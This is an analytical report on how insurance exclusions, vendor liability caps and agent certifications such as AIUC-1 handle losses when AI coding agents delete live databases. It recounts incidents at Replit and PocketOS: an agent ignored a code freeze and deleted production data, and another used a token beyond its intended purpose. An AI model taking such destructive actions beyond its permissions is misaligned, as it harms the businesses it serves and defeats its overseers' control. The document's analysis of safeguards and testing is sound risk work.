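US insurers generally have to file the wording of ordinary commercial policies with state regulators before they use it. These filings are public, unlike most business policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had identified 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

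Those figures count filing records, so they don't show how many insurers are involved. An insurer that wants to use an exclusion nationwide creates dozens of records, and an insurance group may file separately for several subsidiaries and types of policy. The total averages about 82 records per jurisdiction. A filing "in force" allows an insurer to attach the exclusion, but the insurer may not have done so.

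A later article by Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, relies on the same 2,369 records, but its headline does not reflect this difference. Thousands of policies may well carry the exclusion by now, since one large insurer can issue that many, but the count does not show it. The article names five large insurance groups that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April: Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

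Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the endorsements, but he told the trade magazine Claims Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer the magazine also interviewed, thought this would become clear only as policies came up for renewal. She expected rapid adoption but saw a commercial reason for insurers to hold back, because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive and a competitor may offer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

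By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, was describing exclusions as spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. The E&O exclusions matter far more for lost data, because an E&O policy can cover a customer's purely financial loss, and a vendor might have used that cover.

### The argument over excluding AI

Insurers fear that many customers will suffer the same loss at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Coding agents carry a similar risk. If a faulty update caused the $500,000 deletion at 1,000 companies, the losses would total $500 million. That is more than 3% of the whole cyber insurance market in 2025, which the reinsurer Munich Re puts at nearly $15 billion.

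Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on. Lam argues that exclusions can keep cover available, because an underwriter who cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

Lawsuits over AI increased 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Carrier Management. The figures come from Testudo, which underwrites AI risks and so benefits when businesses worry about them. They also provide little information about agents. Patent claims, copyright claims, and claims over privacy and similar personal harms each made up between 10% and 12% of the cases, and McMullin's list of the main subjects of AI litigation does not include deleted data.

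Marsh, one of the largest insurance brokers, opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer said that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes both men. Marsh makes money by arranging cover for businesses, but Studer's point holds regardless. For example, if an employee accepts an agent's suggested command without reading it and the command deletes a table, lawyers could argue for years over whether the loss arose out of AI.

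Others object to the breadth of the wording. Harrington, writing in an insurance magazine, points out that Berkley's clause would make the policy useless if "artificial intelligence" were replaced with "computers". Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, criticise a different clause, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. They are lawyers who represent policyholders in disputes with insurers.

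The insurers' concern about simultaneous losses is reasonable, but these clauses are too broad. They exclude one firm's isolated mistake as well as the failure of a model that thousands of firms use. A cap on the total payout for losses with a common cause would address the concern more directly and leave isolated accidents covered.

### Cyber policies and losses without an attacker

Cyber insurance is the booking company's obvious first option, since it can cover both data recovery and lost income. But most cyber policies pay only after a particular kind of event. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that this is usually a security event, such as unauthorised access or an attack on a server. An agent, however, can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it.

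Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some agent losses. He said the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Claims Journal carried the Reuters report. Armilla stands to gain from worry about this gap, but the 2025 and 2026 deletions show that the gap exists.

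The Replit deletion would have been a difficult claim under this kind of policy. The agent was supposed to have access to the database, and it violated an instruction in a chat rather than bypassing a technical barrier. PocketOS would have had a somewhat better argument, because Cursor's agent used a token for a purpose PocketOS never intended, which might count as unauthorised use. The insurer could answer that PocketOS's own software had used a valid PocketOS token.

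Many cyber policies can also include "system failure" cover, which pays for unplanned outages not caused by an attack, and sometimes for those caused by an employee's mistake. This would suit the booking company much better, but the company would still need to check that the cover includes restoring data as well as lost income, and that the policy treats an agent's mistake like an employee's. The database software did not technically fail, because it carried out the command it received.

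Insurers are changing their cyber policies, mostly to clarify them. For the most part, Claims Journal reports, they are explaining how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Three insurers have described their approach:

- Beazley introduced a "clarifying endorsement" in September on how its cyber product treats AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). It had told Reuters the month before that it was developing new cover as new AI risks emerged.
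- QBE says its cyber policies continue to cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. It regards AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".
- MSIG USA's head of cyber, Ryan Kratz, says insurers will need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to find weaknesses and carry out attacks by itself.

All three focus on attacks or conventional incidents. A business whose own agent deletes its database after a routine request has suffered neither, so the clarified policy may still not clearly cover it. QBE's wording fits the booking company's case worst, because the deletion did not lead to a conventional incident.

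Some executives are also discussing targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not consider a cyber event. For now, most of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited by Recamara (2026) in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*.

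### The vendor's insurance and its terms of service

Tech E&O is the vendor's most relevant policy because its coverage does not require physical damage or an attacker. If the agent was defective and the vendor is liable for the $500,000, this policy should pay. But the insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes, and the vendor's contract with its customer usually limits that to a small amount.

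The terms of two developers that sell coding agents illustrate the usual limits on liability. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's terms for individual users that year set the limit at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100, with a similar exclusion.

If the booking company paid $200 a month for its agent under terms like these, it could recover at most $2,400, less than half of one percent of its loss. It might recover nothing, since its whole claim is for lost data and lost profits. A company with 20 such subscriptions could recover at most $48,000, less than a tenth of the same loss.

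| Possible source of money | Why it would or would not pay | Likely payment towards $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Booking company's general liability policy | It covers only harm to others | Nothing |
| Vendor's general liability policy | Data is not tangible property | Nothing |
| Booking company's cyber policy, security events only | There was no attacker and the agent had valid access | Probably nothing |
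| Booking company's cyber policy with system failure cover | It pays if the wording includes agent mistakes and data recovery | Up to $475,000, assuming a $25,000 deductible |
| Vendor or its tech E&O insurer | The contract limits liability to 12 months' fees | At most $2,400 |

The booking company bears almost the entire loss unless it has good cyber cover, in which case its insurer does. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the rights its customer had, so the cap on the vendor's liability also limits what the insurer can recover.

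The cap also makes the vendor's insurer a weaker outside check on the vendor. A $2,400 liability would be below the deductible on almost any business policy, so the vendor might make few insurance claims even if its product regularly deleted databases.

Large customers can negotiate higher limits, and some courts refuse to enforce a limit after gross negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also overrides such limits, but not for professional data like the booking company's.

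When a model developer only supplies another company's product, the customer's contract for the agent is with that company. PocketOS, for example, was using Cursor, so its contract was with Cursor's maker, Anysphere, rather than with the model developer, Anthropic. PocketOS also had customers of its own, the car rental firms that lost their bookings. Such a business can owe its customers far more than it can recover from its suppliers, unless its customer contracts contain a similar liability cap.

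### Insurance written for AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover for AI losses. Claims Journal lists Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as covering risks such as underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. National Law Review reports that Armilla introduced its product in partnership with Lloyd's. Another provider, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), links its insurance to an audit against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1.

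Insurance products differ in what triggers payment, which matters a great deal for deletions. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, and its basic form pays when a model performs worse than its provider promised. Armilla's first Lloyd's product was similar. Armilla assessed a model's performance and how likely it was to get worse, and the policy compensated the customer if it did.

A policy that depends only on average performance suits a model that makes the same kind of decision many times, such as one that detects fraudulent payments. It is poorly suited to rare, disastrous mistakes. Suppose a vendor promises that its agent will complete 95% of tasks correctly. The agent completes 9,700 out of 10,000 correctly but deletes the booking company's database during one of the other 300. The policy would not pay, because the agent's 97% success rate is above the promised 95%. The booking company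 needs a policy that covers the financial consequences of an individual mistake, whatever the agent's overall record.

Affirmative cover is also harder to buy than an ordinary policy. According to Rosanes's article on contractors, no "admitted" product in the United States fills the gap the exclusions leave. An admitted insurer holds a state licence and generally files its forms and prices with the regulator. Lloyd's underwriters mostly sell to US businesses through a separate market for unusual risks, where regulators have less control over wording and price. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO first dealt with cyber risks in general liability policies.

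Lyons expects AI risk to follow the same path as cyber risk, which insurers first covered unintentionally, then excluded, and finally covered under separate policies. That is plausible, but affirmative cover will help with deletions only if insurers write it for agents' actions as well as for poor answers.

### What insurers ask before they sell

Sellers of affirmative cover examine the AI itself. Munich Re and Armilla assess a model's performance before they insure it, and AIUC requires its own audit. But a performance assessment may show little about whether an agent can reach a customer's live data.

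Ordinary insurers ask more general questions about AI, if they ask any. Hopkins suggested that Lloyd's insurers ask on their application forms who checks the AI's output and what qualifications they have, what training users receive, whether clients have agreed to the use of their confidential data, and how well the system resists cyberattacks. These questions suit a law firm that drafts documents with a chatbot, but an underwriter would not learn from them whether an agent can write to a production database or when somebody last tested restoring from a backup, the two facts that mattered most in the 2025 and 2026 deletions.

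Hopkins's list is also only a proposal, not evidence that any insurer asks these questions. Fenwick, a law firm, advises policyholders that insurers may narrow AI coverage through application questions and definitions rather than a single obvious exclusion. An application question could therefore help an insurer refuse a claim later without making any agent safer.

None of the exclusions, endorsements or public statements from ordinary insurers makes cover depend on separating an agent from live data, limiting its credentials or testing backups, though individual underwriters may require these safeguards privately. The closest established practice is cyber insurers asking about backups, which they began doing because of ransomware. PocketOS kept its accessible backups in the same volume as its live data. An insurer would have found this problem by asking whether the company had separate copies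 that the agent's credentials could not delete, but not by asking only whether backups existed.

One of Hopkins's questions, about how contracts divide the risk and whether they exclude consequential losses, applies directly to agents. An underwriter who asked the booking company for its vendor's terms would see that the insurer could recover almost nothing from the vendor after a deletion, and would then have good reason to ask what the agent can delete.

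## What standards and certificates for agents test

The common certificates cover different things, so an insurer or customer who wants to know what an agent can delete may not learn it from the certificate a vendor provides. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1, the newest of the three, includes tests of how an agent behaves.

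### What each would have found at Replit

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard. An auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, has named the people responsible, assesses the risks of its AI systems, reviews its own work and corrects failures. Certificates were available well before the Replit deletion. The US accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB approved the following May.

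At Replit, such an auditor would have asked for the agent's risk assessment and might have noticed that it omitted the agent's access to live data. But the assessment could also have covered this risk and rated it acceptable, since the standard leaves that judgement largely to the company. Nobody would have had to run the agent. After the deletion, Replit would have had to look for the cause and correct it, which it did anyway.

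SOC 2 belongs to the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the SOC 2 criteria as the framework that licensed, independent accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Type 2, the more demanding version, examines whether the controls worked over several months.

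If Replit had included availability, the accountant would have looked at its backups and how it tested recovery. The result would probably have been favourable, since the rollback worked. A SOC 2 report also lists the controls that a vendor expects its customers to operate. Replit's list would have been the natural place to state that developers had to separate their own databases. Jason Lemkin might still not have seen it, because vendors usually give these reports only to business customers who ask for them and agree to keep them confidential.

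Neither audit would have shown that the agent would ignore a code freeze, because neither requires anyone to test its behaviour.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The startup AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 and pairs it with insurance. According to KPMG, whose US firm holds an AIUC-1 certificate, AIUC developed the standard with the Cloud Security Alliance, the research organisation MITRE and the law firm Orrick. As a supplement to its *Response to Consultation*, AIUC submitted the full text of the July 2026 release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

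The release has 51 active requirements in six areas:

- **Data and privacy** (8 requirements) covers what data an agent can reach, the separation of customers' data, and the protection of passwords and tokens.
- **Security** (10) covers attacks on the agent, users' access rights, and actions outside the agent's authorised scope.
- **Safety** (12) covers harmful or off-topic outputs, testing before release, and ways for people to intervene.
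- **Reliability** (4) covers false statements and unsafe tool calls.
- **Accountability** (15) covers plans for failures, approval of changes, checks on suppliers, and logs.
- **Society** (2) covers help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass destruction.

Most requirements contain core items, marked "should", and supplementary items, marked "may", which a vendor can leave out. Some entire requirements are also optional, including the one that users be able to pause or stop an agent.

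The vendor first decides which agents to have assessed. Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, says that companies with several agents typically begin with the highest-risk ones. An accredited auditor then examines the vendor's policies, settings and records, while AIUC tests the product. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The vendor must repeat the technical tests at least quarterly and the full audit every year.

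The quarterly tests look for harmful and off-topic outputs, false statements, risks that the customer has defined, and tool calls that exceed the agent's authority. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a catalogue of compliance rules, marks the tool-call test as mandatory. The standard separately calls for adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the product fail, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read or simulating malicious tool calls.

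AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Early in 2026 it mostly tidied the text, merging two requirements into others. The July version includes detailed guidance for coding agents under two requirements. One covers handling credentials. An agent should detect any that users paste into a prompt, keep them out of the code it generates, and securely store any it needs. The other covers writing safer code, for example by using database queries that resist injected commands and checking that suggested software packages exist.

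This guidance deals mainly with the code an agent writes. The damage in the 2025 and 2026 deletions came from commands the agent ran. A coding agent could write flawless queries for a customer's website and still run a command that deletes the database behind it.

Neither the text of the standard nor Cursor's account of its certification gives a price.

### Whether a certified agent could still delete a database

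The requirements most relevant to destructive commands cover data access, unauthorised actions and tool calls. The table compares them with the two best-documented deletions and also lists two safeguards that are not in the July text.

| Safeguard | Place in AIUC-1 | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to authorised systems and data | Core | Uncertain, since the database was part of its task | Would probably have stopped it, if the limit covered Railway's API |
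| Check tool calls before they run | Core | Uncertain; depends on what the check looks for | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Outside test of tool calls every quarter | Core | Could have exposed the weakness beforehand | Could have exposed the weakness beforehand |
| Human approval for sensitive operations | Supplementary | Would have stopped it, if the person refused | Would have stopped it, if the person refused |
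| Run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment | Supplementary | Only if the sandbox excluded the live database | Probably, if the sandbox hid the token or blocked Railway |
| Separate development from live data | Absent | Would have stopped it | PocketOS had a separate environment, but the token crossed it |
| Tested backups that the agent cannot delete | Absent | Recovery worked anyway | Would have shortened the outage |

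A product like Replit's could meet the core requirements. An agent must stay within its "intended scope and authorized privileges", but Replit's agent needed the database to do its work, and the same database held live data. An auditor could have confirmed that the agent reached only approved services without noticing that the live data should have been in a separate database. Lemkin's freeze also left the agent's technical privileges unchanged.

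Human approval is the supplementary item that would have made the most difference. AIUC explains in its response to the Financial Stability Board that a company may prefer automated monitoring or transaction limits to human approval, depending on what it has approved the agent to do. That is reasonable for a customer service agent issuing small refunds, where a person would have to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day. It is harder to justify for deleting a production database, which is rare and can be impossible to undo. Approval also fails if users click through without reading, which is a reason to ask for it less often while still requiring it for the most harmful commands.

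The July 2026 deletion on Supabase would have been even harder to catch, because the command did not look destructive. AIUC-1 suggests validating a tool call's parameters before the call runs, and a check that recognised the live database's address would have caught the command.

AIUC's standard has no requirement on backups, which is surprising because AIUC recognises the problem elsewhere. It recommends that financial institutions measure how long they need to reverse an agent's mistakes and include recovery in their tests. Its own standard requires plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and false statements that cost customers money, but not specifically for data that an agent has destroyed. A vendor could treat such a deletion as a harmful output, though that requirement's examples are offensive or discriminatory content. Sensiba says the quarterly updates take real incidents into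 account, but the text still did not mention backups a year after the Replit deletion and almost three months after the PocketOS incident.

The standard also suggests, in an optional transparency requirement, that vendors document which security duties belong to the platform and which to the customer. This would have addressed the unspoken assumption behind the Replit accident more directly than most of the core items, and making it mandatory would take little effort.

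### Cursor's certificate

Cursor is a certified product whose agent has deleted a customer's live data. According to Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, the product went through two rounds of tests with several thousand scenarios, including some on unsafe commands and data deletion, and passed. The tests covered both the desktop editor and Cursor's cloud agents. The announcement is undated but was online by August 2026, so the certificate probably came after the PocketOS deletion in April.

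These tests resemble the accidents much more closely than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 does. They examined the model and its harness, including Auto-review, a feature that evaluates risky commands before they run. But the testers used "a representative enterprise configuration". A large company may have administrators who set rules and keep the protections on, while a small company such as PocketOS may rely on the product's default settings. A customer would need the full report, which Cursor offers through its trust portal, to know whether the tested settings match its own.

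The certificate also covers only the agent product, so it would not cover Railway's API or the token that PocketOS had left in a file. AIUC accepts this limit in its response to the Financial Stability Board, where it proposes wording that a provider's certificates do "not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is well configured and controlled. AIUC also distinguishes certification, which shows that a product meets set criteria, from an assessment of whether controls work in one customer's environment.

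Even a large number of tests cannot rule out a rare failure. KPMG's certified product, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests without showing a critical or major vulnerability, CFO Dive reports. If 900 independent tests had all checked for the same failure and the agent had passed every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300, at 95% confidence. The KPMG tests covered several risks, from false statements to hidden instructions, so fewer than 900 tested for any one of them.

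This calculation is only a guide, because testers choose difficult scenarios and an agent may fail less often in ordinary work. It may also fail in ordinary situations that no tester thought of. The Replit and PocketOS deletions happened during routine work without an attacker, so a test programme that focused on hostile instructions could miss failures like these. Moras says Cursor's tests covered both benign and adversarial conditions, but gives no figures for each.

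The product also changes between tests. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after a change to its model, tools, permissions or instructions. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must decide which changes need formal approval and record that approval. Its outside tests take place every three months, so a coding agent that switches models the week after a test could run on the new model for nearly three months before an outsider examines it.

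### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, describes this combination of roles as the most serious of three structural concerns about the scheme. Zeltser credits the argument to Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. The closest precedent in the article is the rating agencies that took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

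A certifier that also sells insurance has a financial reason to be lenient, because it would lose the customers it fails and the insurance it could have sold them. No outside body checks AIUC's work in the way that ANAB checks the firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. When the standard requires "expert third parties" to test tool calls, AIUC currently fills that role. It is independent of the vendor but has a financial interest in issuing the certificate.

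According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to refuse certificates to dangerous products, because AIUC pays if a certified agent causes a loss. Rating agencies had no such stake in the debts they rated. The argument has some force, and the insurance would be the scheme's best feature if the losses were large and AIUC bore them.

There are reasons to doubt both conditions when an agent deletes data. A vendor may be certified without buying the insurance. Drata, a compliance software company, writes in *New Framework Support* (2026) that insurance "can be paired" with the standard. If an uninsured vendor's agent deletes a database, AIUC loses some reputation but pays nothing. If the vendor is insured, the liability cap in its contract may leave AIUC with little to pay. The founders' argument also depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, because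 companies that sell specialist insurance often pass most of the risk to larger insurers.

The incentive is stronger for accidents that produce big claims, such as an agent exposing the records of millions of people. It could also work for data deletions if AIUC sold policies that paid customers directly for lost data and published how many certified agents had caused claims. Publishing those counts would let buyers compare the certificate with results instead of relying on an argument about incentives.

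Some of the conflict of interest is common to the whole industry. Companies also choose and pay their own SOC 2 auditors, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged confidence in SOC 2. His other two concerns are the vendor's choice of auditor and its freedom to define the scope. He points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. AIUC did propose a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

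Zeltser still considers a certificate useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test. A buyer worried about deletions could also ask whether any test scenario gave the agent working credentials for a live database.

More auditors have entered the market. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also offers the audit of a company's policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Having more auditors reduces dependence on any one of them but leaves the testing and the final decision with AIUC. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create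 "correlated false confidence".

Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). This combination makes sense for lost data, because a SOC 2 report that includes availability would cover backups, which AIUC-1 leaves out. The AICPA's reputation may also persuade more buyers to ask for the certificate. The partnership would answer the conflict-of-interest criticism only if the AICPA, or another body that doesn't sell insurance, took over some of AIUC's decisions.

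### How many agent products disclose tests

Known holders of AIUC-1 include two sellers of coding agents, Cursor and Replit's competitor Lovable. The others with public announcements work mostly in finance and accounting. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help auditors, announced its certificate in May. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, a financial software company, followed in November. KPMG, Fieldguide and BlackLine each described itself as the first in its category to be certified. The categories are narrow, but the claims suggest that most of these companies' competitors had no certificate at the time.

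Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues from several universities published the 2025 AI Agent Index in February 2026. It covers 30 prominent agent products, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and agents for business workflows. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields about things such as its developer, abilities, autonomy, evaluations and safety features. They used public documents and asked the developers for corrections, but did not test the products themselves.

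Of the 30 products, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety document (a system card) written specifically for the agent. By contrast, the researchers found a security or compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, for all but five products. Most vendors had therefore accepted outside audits, but those audits did not cover how the agent behaved.

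The figures measure only what vendors disclose. A vendor may run thousands of tests and publish none, perhaps because the results would help attackers or competitors. The sample also favours well-known products, so it is weak evidence about small vendors, which probably disclose less. The survey covers information up to the end of 2025, before Fieldguide, KPMG and BlackLine announced their certificates. A repeat would probably find more outside testing. It would need to record what the tests covered, because a certificate for an accounting assistant and one for a coding agent with database access are evidence about very different risks.

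### Public standards in December 2026

Governments and public bodies have moved more slowly than AIUC, though their standards do not come with insurance to sell.

NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It supports standards written by industry, open protocols for agent communication, and research on agents' security and identity. The identity research is directly relevant to accidents like the one at PocketOS. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework applies to AI in general, and Zeltser notes that it offers no direct path to certification.

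The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. Companies do not have to use them, but a high-risk system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers. A draft on quality management was released for public comment in October 2025. The set was still incomplete in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly so that companies would have standards to work with before the rules apply. Even when complete, the standards will have no legal effect for a general coding agent, because it is not high-risk.

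Singapore's framework for agentic AI addresses the problem more directly. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, name the people accountable for it, and require human approval for important steps, such as irreversible actions. The last recommendation is much like the supplementary item in AIUC-1. But the framework is guidance that companies apply themselves, and it doesn't require an audit.

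OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and agents that go beyond their intended role. It describes risks and countermeasures, so a vendor cannot pass or fail it, although AIUC-1 links its requirements to the list. A certificate for a coding agent would not change whether developers let it proceed automatically. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers do this, which gives the agent all of the developer's own permissions.

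The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is at the earliest stage of work on agent standards. In July 2026 it announced a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, according to *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026). Such groups do preparatory work for standards but do not issue them.

| Standard or framework | State of the work | Voluntary, contractual or legal? |
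|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use, with accredited certifiers | Voluntary, unless a customer's contract requires it |
| SOC 2 | In use; revised criteria open for comment | Voluntary, but large customers often require it by contract |
| AIUC-1 | In use; revised quarterly | Voluntary, unless a customer's contract requires it |
| NIST's work on agents | Initiative under way since early 2026 | Voluntary |
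| European standards for the AI Act | Incomplete in July 2026 | Voluntary, but a way to meet legal duties for high-risk systems |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026 | Voluntary |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published in December 2025 | Voluntary |
| ITU focus group | Announced in July 2026 | No standard yet |

None of these is a legal requirement for a general coding agent. The AICPA's proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria may have the widest reach in the near term, because many software companies already buy the audit. The comment period runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A criterion on what automated agents may delete would apply to many vendors through contracts they have already signed, without a new law or certificate.

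Contracts protect some customers better than others. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it. A bank can refuse to buy a coding agent until the vendor shows that the agent's credentials cannot reach the backups. PocketOS or a single developer usually accepts the vendor's standard terms online, and gets the same protection only if the vendor makes it the default.

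## Theory of how insurers, certifiers and reporting duties reduce risk

A small customer can rarely make a vendor change its product, but an insurer that covers thousands of such customers might. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue more generally in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers already do some of the work of safety regulators and sometimes do it better.

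### How an insurer could act as a regulator

Economists have usually worried about the opposite effect. Insurance creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care to avoid a loss when somebody else will pay for it. Ben-Shahar and Logue reply that the insurer then has its own reason to prevent the loss, and often knows better how to do it. Their argument has five steps:

1. The insurer has already collected the premium, so it gains from every covered loss that it prevents.
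2. It sees claims from many policyholders and pools data with other insurers. It can therefore learn which precautions work, while a single company may have too few accidents to tell.
3. It charges careful customers less.
4. It can advise customers, make a precaution a condition of cover, or refuse to insure them.
5. After a loss it investigates, and it can refuse to pay a customer who gave false answers on the application.

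Competition among insurers should help reduce risk, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from its rivals. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that regulators tend to impose one safety level on everyone, while insurers can price each precaution and let customers choose. For example, a company whose agent works only on disposable test data could decline an expensive safeguard that a bank would buy.

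In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply that although insurers fight moral hazard, most of this work only offsets risk that insurance created. If a company stops testing its backups because it is insured, and its insurer then makes it resume the tests, the company is only as safe as it was before it bought insurance. To count as regulation, insurance would have to reduce losses below what companies would have had without it.

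Cristian Trout, a researcher who later joined AIUC, defends regulation by insurance but concedes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that customers may resent an insurer's safety advice, that the insurer may be sued if the advice is bad, and that competitors can copy it. An insurer that pays for research therefore bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals.

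The two sides disagree mainly about how often the right conditions exist. Insurance can reduce losses below the uninsured level when:

- the people who could prevent a loss would otherwise bear too little of it or underestimate it;
- the insurer knows which precautions work and can check them for less than they save;
- the price or terms of the policy depend on those precautions;
- the insurer keeps enough of the benefit to make its effort worthwhile.

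When all four conditions hold, Ben-Shahar and Logue are right that insurance can reduce risk. If an insurer cannot check precautions or does not reward them, Abraham and Schwarcz are right to doubt that it will, and the policy may simply add moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, predicts that insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders and least with small accidents that harm a company's own customers, because unhappy customers already push the company to take care. A deleted customer database is an accident of the second type, and the loss is usually far below Trout's $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect insurers to prevent ordinary deletions. But he acknowledges that companies take too little care when customers cannot see how safe a product is. Jason Lemkin, for example, did not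 know that his app had only one database.

### A deletion that costs $500,000

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting a company's live database, at a cost of $500,000. The expected loss is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000 a year. A safeguard that checks the agent's commands costs $4,000 a year and halves the chance of a deletion. This reduces the expected loss by $5,000 a year, for a net gain of $1,000. Whether anyone buys the safeguard depends on who would bear the loss.

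| Who decides | Yearly saving to them | Yearly cost | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that bears the whole loss | $5,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Vendor that owes at most $2,400 per deletion | $24 | $4,000 | No |
| Fully insured company that pays the same premium either way | $0 | $4,000 | No |
| Insurer and customer together, if checking the safeguard costs $3,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | No |
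| Insurer and customer together, if the insurer checks only after a claim | $5,000 | About $4,030 | Yes |

Under the contract terms described earlier, the vendor's liability here is $2,400 (12 months' fees at $200 a month). The safeguard would pay for itself only if each deletion cost the vendor at least $400,000 in damages and lost business. Liability insurance would not change this, because the insurer would owe no more than the vendor. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI likewise says that insurance for AI companies in general is unlikely to work without liability.

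The cap also shifts the loss to an insurer that is less able to prevent it. Ben-Shahar and Logue find that a manufacturer's liability insurer studies how the product is designed and tested, while the victims' own insurers rarely know which products they use. With a low cap, the customer's cyber insurer pays for the deletion. That insurer may have thousands of customers using dozens of agents, and no right to inspect any vendor.

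That insurer could offer a $5,000 discount to customers who install the safeguard. But every customer would want the discount, so the insurer would have to check who had installed it. If each check costs $3,000, the safeguard and the check together cost $2,000 more than they save, and the insurer is better off charging everyone the same price.

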